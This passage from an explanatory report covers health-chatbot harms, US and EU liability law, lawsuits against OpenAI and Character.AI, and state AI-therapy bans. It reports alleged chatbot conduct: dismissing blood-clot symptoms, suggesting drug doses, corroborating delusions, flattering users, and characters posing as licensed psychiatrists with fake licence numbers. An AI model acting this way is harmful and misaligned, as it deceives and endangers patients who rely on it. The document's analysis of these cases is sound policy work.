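The easiest way to improve the data is for doctors to ask patients about their AI use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* gives clinicians a structure for this, and *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a single-patient case report, recommends asking which models a patient uses, how often and for what. If staff recorded every patient's answers, a repeat of the Danish search would have a proper denominator, the number of patients who use AI.

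### Proposals for reporting chatbot harms

DeVerna and colleagues want a system modelled on adverse event reporting. Users would have a right to access their own health conversations, so they could show them to a doctor. Companies would disclose how their models handle health questions and which exchanges they flag internally, and someone outside the company would collect and investigate the reports. DeVerna and colleagues also want independent researchers to have continuing access to the deployed systems, in every language those systems support, because a company that reports on itself decides what counts as harm.

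Morrin and colleagues call for surveillance that follows people over time and relates harm to model updates. According to Epocrates, an August 2026 paper in JAMA Network Open calls for standardised reporting so that regulators can compare chatbots and notice changes. The FDA's proposed monitoring of AI devices after sale would not cover ChatGPT unless the agency treated it as a device.

A register of reports would probably catch unusual injuries, such as another bromide poisoning. It would do little to help count common harms like suicide or a late cancer diagnosis, for which researchers need usage data and a comparison group more than further cases. A legal right to the data may not be enough to get it. The EU already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access, but DeVerna and colleagues report that they have fallen well short of complying.

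Privacy is the most serious objection to reporting chatbot conversations about suicide. Some people confide in chatbots because they fear what might happen if they told a professional. If they believed a chatbot passed such conversations to the authorities, some would stop talking about suicide at all. Removing names from the reports would reduce that risk, but researchers could not learn what happened to the person without some way to link a conversation to a later hospital stay or death.

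## Who is liable when a chatbot's advice injures someone

Someone who sues a company over an injury from its chatbot's advice can win a civil case by showing that her account is more likely true than not. She does not have to show how many other people chatbots have injured, and she can demand chat logs and internal test results that researchers cannot get. As of December 2026, no American court appears to have reached a verdict on a chatbot's medical advice, so lawyers are arguing from rules that judges made for doctors, manufacturers and publishers.

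### The blood clot in Winters v. OpenAI

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. No court has yet tested his claims. He alleges that he began asking GPT-4o about long-running health problems in June 2024, and that it told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, he also alleges that it wrote him a recovery plan and repeatedly assured him that his dizziness, unstable blood pressure and tender groin were not serious. Quartz (2026) reports that the chatbot allegedly told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and allegedly said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes.

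Groin tenderness can be a sign of a clot in a leg vein, and sitting still for long periods makes such clots more likely. On 13 July 2025 Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which clots block the lungs' arteries, and nearly died. He alleges that his doctors attributed it to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

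### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Winters must prove four things:

1. Duty: OpenAI had to take reasonable care not to injure him.
2. Breach: it failed to take that care.
3. Causation: with proper care, he would probably have escaped the injury.
4. Damage: he suffered a real loss.

Damage is the easiest element to prove. Besides the embolism, Winters says he lost his job, ministry and home, according to Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers.

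A doctor's duty begins when she agrees to treat a patient. Nobody at OpenAI agreed to treat Winters, so he cannot bring an ordinary malpractice claim. But companies generally owe reasonable care to the people they can expect to use their products, and OpenAI reports that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI disputed its duty in a different kind of case, asking a Florida federal court to dismiss a claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. That argument is weaker against Winters, who was the user and had described his symptoms.

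Breach is harder to prove than in a malpractice case, where another doctor testifies about what a competent colleague would have done. There is no agreed equivalent for a chatbot. A jury could compare ChatGPT with a doctor, a careful software company or rival chatbots, and the choice might decide the case. A model that misses 8% of emergencies could compare badly with a specialist but well with its rivals. One wrong answer also doesn't prove breach, because a careful company can release a model that sometimes errs. Winters has better evidence, pointing out that OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-4o acknowledged an unresolved risk of emotional overreliance before he was hurt.

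Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court can presume that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law exists to prevent. Winters says OpenAI broke California's ban on practising medicine without a licence. Judges have not always accepted this reasoning. In 1926, after a chiropractor's patient became paralysed, New York's highest court ruled that the chiropractor's lack of a medical licence did not show carelessness. New York's legislature later reversed that rule.

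Causation may be the hardest element to prove. Suppose, with invented figures, that without ChatGPT Winters had a 70% chance of seeing a doctor in time, and that the doctor would then have had a 60% chance of preventing the embolism. His chance of avoiding it would have been only 42%, so he would probably have been injured anyway and should lose, however bad the advice was. Some states let a malpractice patient claim part of the damages for a lost chance of recovery, but California and Florida do not. Winters avoids this problem if he proves that the advice to rest helped cause the clot, because then it no longer matters whether a doctor would have found it.

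Someone injured by a chatbot's advice has an advantage over most malpractice patients, because a chat log records every word of what it said, while a patient and her doctor may remember a consultation differently. The man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide would have had a much weaker case, because his doctors could not retrieve the conversation.

### The user's own choices, and disclaimers

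OpenAI can argue that Winters chose to trust a chatbot over a doctor. Because he is from Florida but sued in California, the judge may have to choose between the two states' rules on shared blame. If a jury put 60% of the blame on Winters, California's rule would cut a $1 million award to $400,000. He would get nothing under Florida's rule, which bars most negligence claims by plaintiffs who are more than half to blame. Florida exempts medical negligence from that rule, so a patient who was 60% to blame could still collect 40% of the damages from a careless doctor.

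Judges traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, which broke the causal link to anyone else's negligence. Many now ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the death, and a chatbot company has a hard time arguing that it couldn't have if the user wrote to its chatbot about suicide for months.

A disclaimer can help a company in two ways. It may be a contract term in which the user gives up the right to sue, but courts often refuse to enforce such terms for essential services. In 1963 California's Supreme Court struck down one that a hospital had made a patient sign. A disclaimer may also serve as a warning, which makes it less reasonable for the user to rely on the advice. Winters answers that the warnings became less frequent as his conversations went on. A general warning is also a weaker defence when the chatbot goes on to give a named diagnosis and a treatment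 plan. Regulators also face products whose disclaimers contradict how they are presented. *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni, 2026) reports that Doctronic, which has renewed prescriptions in Utah since January 2026, markets itself as an AI doctor while stating that it does not practise medicine.

### Product liability

Under strict liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A product can be defective because the maker built that particular item incorrectly, because the design is unsafe, or because the warnings are inadequate. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases mostly claim unsafe design or inadequate warnings.

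California courts use two tests for defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in Raine v. OpenAI argue that ChatGPT fails this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

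OpenAI would have a serious defense under that second test. Winters wants a court to make ChatGPT refuse to diagnose or suggest treatment and to end conversations automatically in medical emergencies. Those changes might have protected him, but they would also stop ChatGPT from correctly telling other people to go to hospital. Ending a conversation could also be dangerous if the chatbot had not first told the user to call an ambulance.

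OpenAI can also argue that ChatGPT is a service. Strict liability covers products, not services, so a surgeon who operates carefully owes nothing if the operation fails. Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia strictly liable after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges said aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, were different because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass.

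The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, in a case against Google and Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI role-play app. Megan Garcia sued both companies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.

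Medical advice can fall on either side of that distinction. A complaint that ChatGPT named the wrong illness is about what it told the user, which resembles the mushroom encyclopedia case, while a complaint that OpenAI built a system that flatters users and lets its warnings fade is about design. This helps explain why so much of Winters's complaint concerns engagement and emotional reliance. A user who received one wrong answer from an otherwise well-designed chatbot would therefore have a weaker case.

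### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being sued as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A patient therefore usually cannot sue a social network over a stranger's post recommending laetrile. A chatbot composes its own sentences, and the law treats anyone who helps create content as a provider of it. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, told the Daily Journal that his clients' claims do not concern "third-party content".

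Companies can reply that a model reworks other people's text in response to a user's own prompt. This argument is probably weak when a chatbot writes a personal treatment plan, but it is stronger when the chatbot only quotes or links to a clinic selling stem cells. ArentFox Schiff says the Garcia ruling rejected a Section 230 defence, but the companies had not relied on that law when they asked the court to dismiss the case, so whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies remains an open question.

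The companies had argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway wrote that they had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage", so the companies could raise the argument again with more evidence.

Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court has since let New Jersey require out-of-state doctors to hold a New Jersey licence before consulting patients there by telemedicine. The court found that the rule fits a centuries-old tradition and does not trigger strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. But the case concerned human doctors, and a rule about who may practise is easier to defend than one about what a program may tell its users.

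### Practising medicine without a licence

Pennsylvania has avoided most of these arguments by suing as a licensing authority. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed in Commonwealth Court on 1 May, asks the court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine unlawfully. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, the department does not have to show that anyone was injured.

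The state alleges that a character called Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number, and said it had the authority to assess whether medication could help a depressed patient. A false licence number is easier to prove than bad advice because the state keeps the register. Athni points out that the harder question is whether the company is liable for characters its users create. The company can also argue that a role-play character is fiction.

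The problem extends beyond one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's conversations with characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. All five gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked. The reporter had picked or written doctor characters, so the test shows that the apps allow such claims but doesn't measure how often users meet a fake doctor by accident.

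Private plaintiffs now use the same idea. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, accuses OpenAI of breaking California law. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him dosages and reassured him when he went against his doctor, and that he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he started using it. Later in October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

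### Where the lawsuits stand

| Case | Court and filing date | Main allegation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal court, Middle District of Florida, October 2024 | A chatbot contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived in May 2025; settlement and dismissal in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | San Francisco Superior Court, August 2025 | ChatGPT isolated a 16-year-old from his family and coached his suicide | Pending in the coordinated California proceeding |
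| Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies | Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, May 2026 | Chatbots posed as licensed clinicians | No reported ruling |
| Turner-Scott v. OpenAI | California state court, May 2026 | ChatGPT advised a 19-year-old on drug doses before a fatal overdose | Pending |
| Winters v. OpenAI | San Francisco Superior Court, July 2026 | ChatGPT dismissed signs of a blood clot | Pending in the coordinated California proceeding |
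| Rosenthal's suit against OpenAI | Under California law, October 2026 | ChatGPT gave unlicensed advice on mental health and medicines | Pending |
| Epilepsy death suit against OpenAI | California state court, October 2026 | ChatGPT designed a withdrawal schedule for anti-seizure medicine | Pending |

Garcia's case ended before a jury could hear it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. Nolan's (2026) *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked* reports that the companies agreed in principle to settle several similar suits at the same time. As a result, no appeal court will review Conway's reasoning in Garcia's case, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

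The California cases will probably produce the next important rulings. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them, including Raine, and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). One San Francisco judge now handles pretrial proceedings, so a single decision on Section 230 or on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect every case. Most of the original 12 concern suicide, delusions or other psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), whereas Winters alleges a missed physical illness.

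States have also begun to sue. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, mainly for making false claims of safety. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists dangerous medical advice among the harms the states cite. A state that sues over deceptive claims usually does not have to prove that the claims injured a particular person, so these cases avoid the causation problem. They may change how OpenAI behaves without compensating anyone its chatbot hurt.

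### Borrowing the pharmacist's duty

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old California student, died in 2025 after taking alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects. ChatGPT had reportedly warned him that mixing kratom and Xanax was dangerous, then suggested a dose of Xanax anyway. His parents sued OpenAI in the Turner-Scott case. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*).

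One proposal for cases like Nelson's is that courts should hold a chatbot's maker to the duties of a pharmacist, who also gives drug advice to people she did not diagnose. Three court decisions supply the content:

- In Happel v. Wal-Mart (Illinois, 2002), a pharmacy's computer held a record of a customer's allergy and raised an alert, but the pharmacist overrode it. The court found a narrow duty to warn, because the pharmacy already had the information and a phone call would have cost almost nothing.
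- In Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin (Indiana, 1994), the court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a dangerous prescription when the customer uses it up unreasonably fast.
- In Cottam v. CVS (Massachusetts, 2002), a pharmacy handed out a short list of side effects that left out a serious one. The court held that a pharmacy that takes on the job of giving such information must give it completely.

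Nelson had told ChatGPT about the kratom, and he had been talking with it for 18 months, long enough for a pattern to show. ChatGPT gave him an incomplete warning, which may have made the danger seem manageable. Supporters add that this duty depends only on what the user has already disclosed, so companies would not need to monitor everyone.

The comparison with pharmacists has several weaknesses. A pharmacist works from a prescription and a record, while a chatbot has only what somebody typed, which may be incomplete or fictional. Many states still impose no general duty on pharmacists to warn customers, and the Illinois court kept its own duty narrow. To notice a pattern over 18 months, the company would have to keep sensitive conversations for that long, which weakens the claim about privacy. The duty also covers only medicines, so it would suit the epilepsy case well but would not help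 Winters.

Companies that fear such a duty may refuse to answer drug questions, and users may then turn to online forums. No published study has measured how often chatbots refuse these questions or where users go afterwards. Still, the Illinois decision gives courts a sensible starting point for the clearest cases, in which a user names two drugs that are dangerous together.

### The EU's new product liability rules

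On 9 December 2026, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive replaces its 1985 rules. The new directive defines software as a product, including software people use online, while American courts are still arguing about whether software is one. It applies only to products put on the market after that date, so the old rules cover claims over older chatbot models unless a later update substantially changed the product.

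The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Several features would help someone like Winters:

- Damage includes medically recognised harm to a person's psychological health.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.
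- A company cannot use its terms and conditions to exclude liability.

A company can still escape liability by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict that defence. The bigger uncertainty is whether the law covers a chatbot's advice, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's top court ruled that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic reaction. AI companies will argue that a chatbot's advice is information too, injured users will reply that the defect lies in the software that produced it, and national courts will have to decide.

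The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Laws that American states have passed

State legislatures debated AI liability in 2026, but no state appears to have passed a general rule on who pays when a chatbot's health advice injures someone. Some have passed narrower laws. California's AB 489 forbids AI systems from using letters such as "MD" or implying that the user is talking to a licensed clinician. Tennessee's SB 1580 prohibits AI from posing as a mental health professional and treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice. Seven states ban AI therapy chatbots, some with fines, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

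Plaintiffs in private lawsuits can still cite violations of these laws as evidence of negligence, as Winters does. California has gone furthest. One 2025 law lets users sue the operators of companion chatbots that break its safety rules, and another stops companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

Athni reports that a bill in the House of Representatives would ban AI from impersonating licensed professionals. In late 2025, however, the president told the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws it considers too obstructive.

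### The privacy gap

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the firms that handle data for them. It protects what a woman tells her doctor about her drinking, but usually not what she types into ChatGPT. It covers a chatbot that a clinic provides to its patients, but not one that a consumer chooses for herself. If she asks her hospital to send her records to a chatbot she chose, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the chatbot's.

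Weaker rules fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users if they disclose data without permission. The discount drug service GoodRx paid $1.5 million in 2023 for sharing users' health information with advertisers such as Facebook and Google. The online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over similar practices. Washington state also lets consumers sue over misuse of their health data. EU data protection law covers health information regardless of who holds it.

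Conversations with a therapist also have a protection in court that chatbot conversations lack. In 1996 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts cannot force a licensed psychotherapist or her patient to reveal what they discussed in treatment. A chatbot holds no licence, so an opponent in a divorce or custody dispute can ask a judge to order the user to hand over her chats. Anyone who sues over a chatbot's advice should also expect to disclose her chats, which in a case like Winters's could include more than a year of conversations about health, work and faith.

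## Restriction: what bans on unapproved care achieve

A ban is supposed to prevent injuries, whereas a lawsuit comes after somebody has been hurt. The reasoning is that if the law makes a risky product hard to sell, most people will stop using it, and those who need care will get it through a regulated channel.

A ban can fail because users move to another product that may be just as dangerous, or because people lose a product that was helping them. In an invented example, a therapy app has 1,000 users in a state, helps 300 of them and seriously harms 10. The state bans it, 800 users move to a general-purpose chatbot that helps and harms people at the same rates, and 200 stop. The ban prevents serious harm to 2 people, but 60 lose the help they were getting. If the chatbot is twice as harmful as the app, the number of people seriously harmed rises from 10 to 16.

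Ephedra's benefit was less than a kilogram of weight loss a month, so banning it deprived users of little. The OxyContin and home HIV test cases had worse results.

### OxyContin and the move to heroin

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill with one that turned gummy when crushed. The change worked like a nationwide ban on the version that was easiest to abuse, though no government had imposed one. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years, but heroin deaths more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

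Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the first trend caused the second. They reasoned that the new pill should matter most where misuse had been most common. Before 2010, the misuse rate ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states until the change, then rose faster in the high-misuse states.

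Alpert and colleagues estimated 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse. At that rate, a 40% fall in misuse would mean about 1.4 extra deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island and 0.3 in Illinois. Nationally, they attribute as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill, but they found no change in total overdose deaths. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, which is some evidence that other opioid policies did not cause it.

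In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as the possible start of a new trend in heroin deaths. The best fit was September 2010, one month after the switch to reformulated OxyContin. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a significant downturn in that quarter. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states that already had both heavy oxycodone use and an established heroin market.

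Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because they found no clear change in the combined death rate but did not rule one out. In three of their four groups of states, combined deaths grew more slowly after the switch to the new pill.

Other researchers dispute how much of this was due to OxyContin. *Exploration of the Complex Interrelationship Between Nonmedical Use of Prescription Opioids* (Tetrault, 2016) summarises a review suggesting that the shift to heroin began before policies to curb opioid prescribing. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but argue that this cannot explain the sharp break in 2010.

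Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, raise a more serious objection. They used sales records, released after a court case, that separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone. OxyContin made up only 3% of oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength. In cities with high OxyContin misuse, generic oxycodone replaced roughly 68% of the lost OxyContin sales. Zhang and Guth found that the new pill had no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths, and that heroin deaths later rose where generic oxycodone had been common. When they left out generic oxycodone, they got the same result as the earlier studies.

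*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that Opana ER, a strong opioid that users could still crush, was another legal substitute. By January 2012 its growth had offset about 41% of the fall in OxyContin. This share and Zhang and Guth's 68% add up to more than 100%, so neither is a precise count of people who switched. When Opana's maker also changed its pill in 2012, the states where Opana had become popular had a further wave of heroin deaths.

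Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) found in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* that the change in West Virginia's overdose deaths fitted the peak in all opioid pill shipments, in the third quarter of 2011, modestly better than it fitted the new OxyContin. Their explanation still involves displacement, with people turning to heroin and fentanyl as legal pills became scarcer.

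The dispute is therefore mostly about where people went and how many died as a result. None of the three national studies that measured overall deaths found a clear fall. The lesson that probably applies best to AI is that restricting one product works poorly when close substitutes stay on sale. Heroin's death toll is a poor guide, because most people who lose a therapy app are not physically dependent on it and ChatGPT is a less dangerous substitute than heroin. Generic oxycodone is a closer comparison because it was a similar product that stayed on sale.

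### Home HIV tests

In late 1987 a company called University Hospital Laboratories asked the FDA to approve a rapid HIV blood test for home use. *The quiet scandal of the HIV home test kit* (Parloff, 2012) reports that the agency declined even to accept the application. In March 1988 the FDA announced that it would consider only tests for use in clinics. It later approved a kit for collecting a sample at home and posting it to a laboratory, but people still could not buy a test that gave the result at home.

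The FDA wanted everyone who took an HIV test to have counselling. A person with a false positive might panic, and one with a false negative might infect a partner. The greatest fear was that someone alone with a positive result would kill himself. Many AIDS activists also opposed almost any testing at the time, because employers and neighbours might use the results against people.

The agency began considering home tests in 2005 and approved the first rapid one, OraQuick, on 3 July 2012. All 17 members of its advisory panel had voted that the benefits outweighed the risks (AP, 2012), even though the test missed more infections when untrained people used it than when professionals did (Malone, *The Next Step for HIV Home Testing*). It could also miss infections less than 90 days old, when people are most infectious.

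According to figures presented to the panel, the test could prevent more than 4,000 infections in its first year, about 8% of the US total. Parloff calls that estimate uncertain, and it depends on how many people at risk would pay up to $60. The founder of the company that applied in 1987 writes in the Washington Examiner's *How the government wasted 25 years before letting people home-test themselves* that a third of the people who wanted a test would take one only at home. He has an obvious interest in the figure, but privacy was an obstacle when people could lose their jobs over a diagnosis.

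Later research supports the claim that home tests reach people whom clinics miss. The eSTAMP trial, published in 2020, randomly assigned 2,665 American men who have sex with men to receive free home tests by post or no home tests. Over a year, 25 men in the home-test group learned that they had HIV, compared with 11 in the other group. The men with home tests also tested far more often. The trial doesn't measure the effect of OraQuick's sales, because its tests were free and came by post, while OraQuick cost $40 in a chemist's shop.

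No trial of that size could detect a small rise in suicide. The World Health Organization recommended self-testing in 2016 after reviewing studies in which serious harm was rare, but those studies were done when HIV was treatable, whereas in 1988 a positive result usually meant an early death. In the Star Tribune's *Drugstores soon will sell tests for HIV*, AIDS advocate Mark Harrington called such fears "a thing of the past" in 2012 because early treatment now saved lives. The fear may have been reasonable at first and persisted after treatment improved.

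For the same reason, multiplying 4,000 infections by 24 years would overstate the harm from the delay, since a diagnosis was less useful before good treatment existed. Parloff's best criticism is that the FDA blocked both the product and the company trials that could have shown whether the fear was justified.

### What the state laws forbid

Seven states have passed laws restricting AI therapy since mid-2025. Six forbid companies from offering it, and Tennessee forbids only pretending to be qualified. The table lists their main terms. Those for the 2026 laws come from Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) and Becker's Behavioral Health.

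| State and year | What the law forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2025 | Offering AI that does a therapist's work, or claiming that an AI can | Administrative help for clinicians; self-help materials |
| Illinois, 2025 | Providing or advertising therapy, with AI or without, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Administrative and supplementary help for clinicians; self-help materials |
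| Maine, 2026 | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional | Administrative and supplementary help for clinicians |
| Vermont, 2026 | Offering mental health services, with AI or without, unless a professional provides them | Tools whose output a professional approves; software devices that one prescribes or recommends; approved research |
| Colorado, 2026 | Stand-alone AI therapy, or marketing AI as equivalent to a therapist | Support that a clinician reviews |
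| Rhode Island, 2026 | Providing or advertising therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Support for clinicians, with limits and client consent |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Developing or deploying AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | Chatbots that make no such claim |

All seven laws bind sellers, clinicians or both. They do not punish a person for confiding in a chatbot.

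The penalties vary more than the prohibitions. The maximum fine in Illinois is $10,000, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), an announcement from the state's licensing department, IDFPR. Nevada's maximum is $15,000. Maine treats a violation as an unfair trade practice. Colorado relies on its licensing boards, according to Sullivan (2026) in *Behavioral Health Law Ledger*. A board can discipline a psychologist who lets a chatbot treat her patients, but a software company has no licence for it to revoke. Colorado also forbids insurers to pay for psychotherapy performed by an AI system, which may worry companies more than a complaint to a board.

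Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, notes that the broadly worded Illinois law covers services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and asks whether that includes meditation apps or mood-tracking journals. Representative Bob Morgan, one of the law's backers, said that relaxation and calming apps would remain available. The self-help exemption covers only materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a company's own description of its product may decide whether the law applies, as with the FDA's intended-use test.

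Laws against chatbots posing as therapists are more common. Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed them in 2026 as part of wider chatbot laws, and Colorado has both kinds. An app that leads users through exercises for panic attacks and is presented as "an AI coach, not a therapist" would probably be legal in Tennessee. In Illinois, its maker would risk a fine if the state decided that the exercises were therapy.

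A ban on posing as a clinician forbids less conduct but can cover more products. It can apply to a role-play character that claims to be a psychiatrist, even if nobody sold the app as therapy. Pennsylvania is suing over this conduct under an older licensing law. Because the product can stay on sale once the false claim is removed, users have little reason to switch to other products and lose little benefit. But the ban prevents only harm caused by deception, so a chatbot that truthfully says it is not a therapist can still agree with a man's delusions for six months.

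### What has happened since the bans

The clearest effect of the Illinois law was that Ash, the therapy app whose users improved in a study without a comparison group, began blocking people in the state within two weeks of the governor signing it. Its notice said the company had decided not to operate in Illinois while the state worked out its policies. In *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*, published by IGPA, a University of Illinois policy institute, Gerke says some apps had already left by September 2025. She doubts that a $10,000 penalty is enough to deter companies, but the threat was evidently enough for Ash, which advertised itself as AI designed for therapy.

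ChatGPT remained available for the same conversations. Gerke says the law stops companies from marketing AI as a therapist but does not stop patients from using a general-purpose chatbot as one. Rinehart calls this a regulatory blind spot.

Ash's withdrawal is consistent with the prediction that app users will move to general-purpose chatbots, but does not confirm it. Neither Gerke nor Rinehart has figures on where Ash's Illinois users went. Some may have found a therapist, and others may have stopped looking for help.

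Researchers could use the OxyContin method to test whether bans change behaviour. Any change should be largest where therapy apps had the most users beforehand. The states' laws took effect at different times, so residents of states without a ban could serve as a comparison. Insurance claims would show visits to therapists, and hospital records would show emergencies after self-harm. Changes in chatbot use would be harder to measure without the companies' figures. Therapy apps may also have too few users for the effect of a ban to show up in a state's hospital admissions.

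### Whether the bans are worth it

Defenders of the bans first argue that companies mislead users. Gerke says that companies were marketing chatbots as virtual therapists although nobody had checked how they were trained or whether they worked. A licence gives someone choosing a human therapist a rough guarantee, and a lonely or frightened person is badly placed to judge a product without one. Some evidence suggests that the presentation matters, since people whose chatbots acted like therapists or promised confidentiality reported relying on them more. Colorado's law bars companies from misleadingly implying that conversations with AI are as confidential as those with a therapist.

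On this view, a ban can still be useful even if it pushes users to ChatGPT. They may get similar replies there, but no company has told them that they are in treatment, so they may be more willing to look for a therapist. This is plausible, though nobody seems to have tested it.

IDFPR's announcement also cites danger to vulnerable people, including a report of a therapist chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. This example is weaker than it sounds because the chatbot was an experimental model that researchers had trained to win users' approval, not an app sold to patients. The tests in which chatbots gave their worst replies to simulated users with mania or psychosis are better evidence, but they covered the general-purpose models that the bans leave available.

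The same gap weakens the argument that these bans protect minors. Illinois presented its law as protection for children, but the best-known teenage deaths linked to chatbots involved Character.AI and ChatGPT, neither of which was sold as therapy. Other new state laws are better aimed at these products. Most chatbot laws passed in 2026 require companies to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, and many add protections for minors. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, so bans on AI therapy are a small part of legislatures' work on chatbots.

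Critics say that the bans protect therapists as well as patients. In Illinois, IDFPR lists "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers among the law's purposes, and the state's social workers' association helped to develop the law. This motive does not prove that the policy is bad, since a law can protect both jobs and patients, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that patients benefit, particularly those who cannot get an appointment with a provider.

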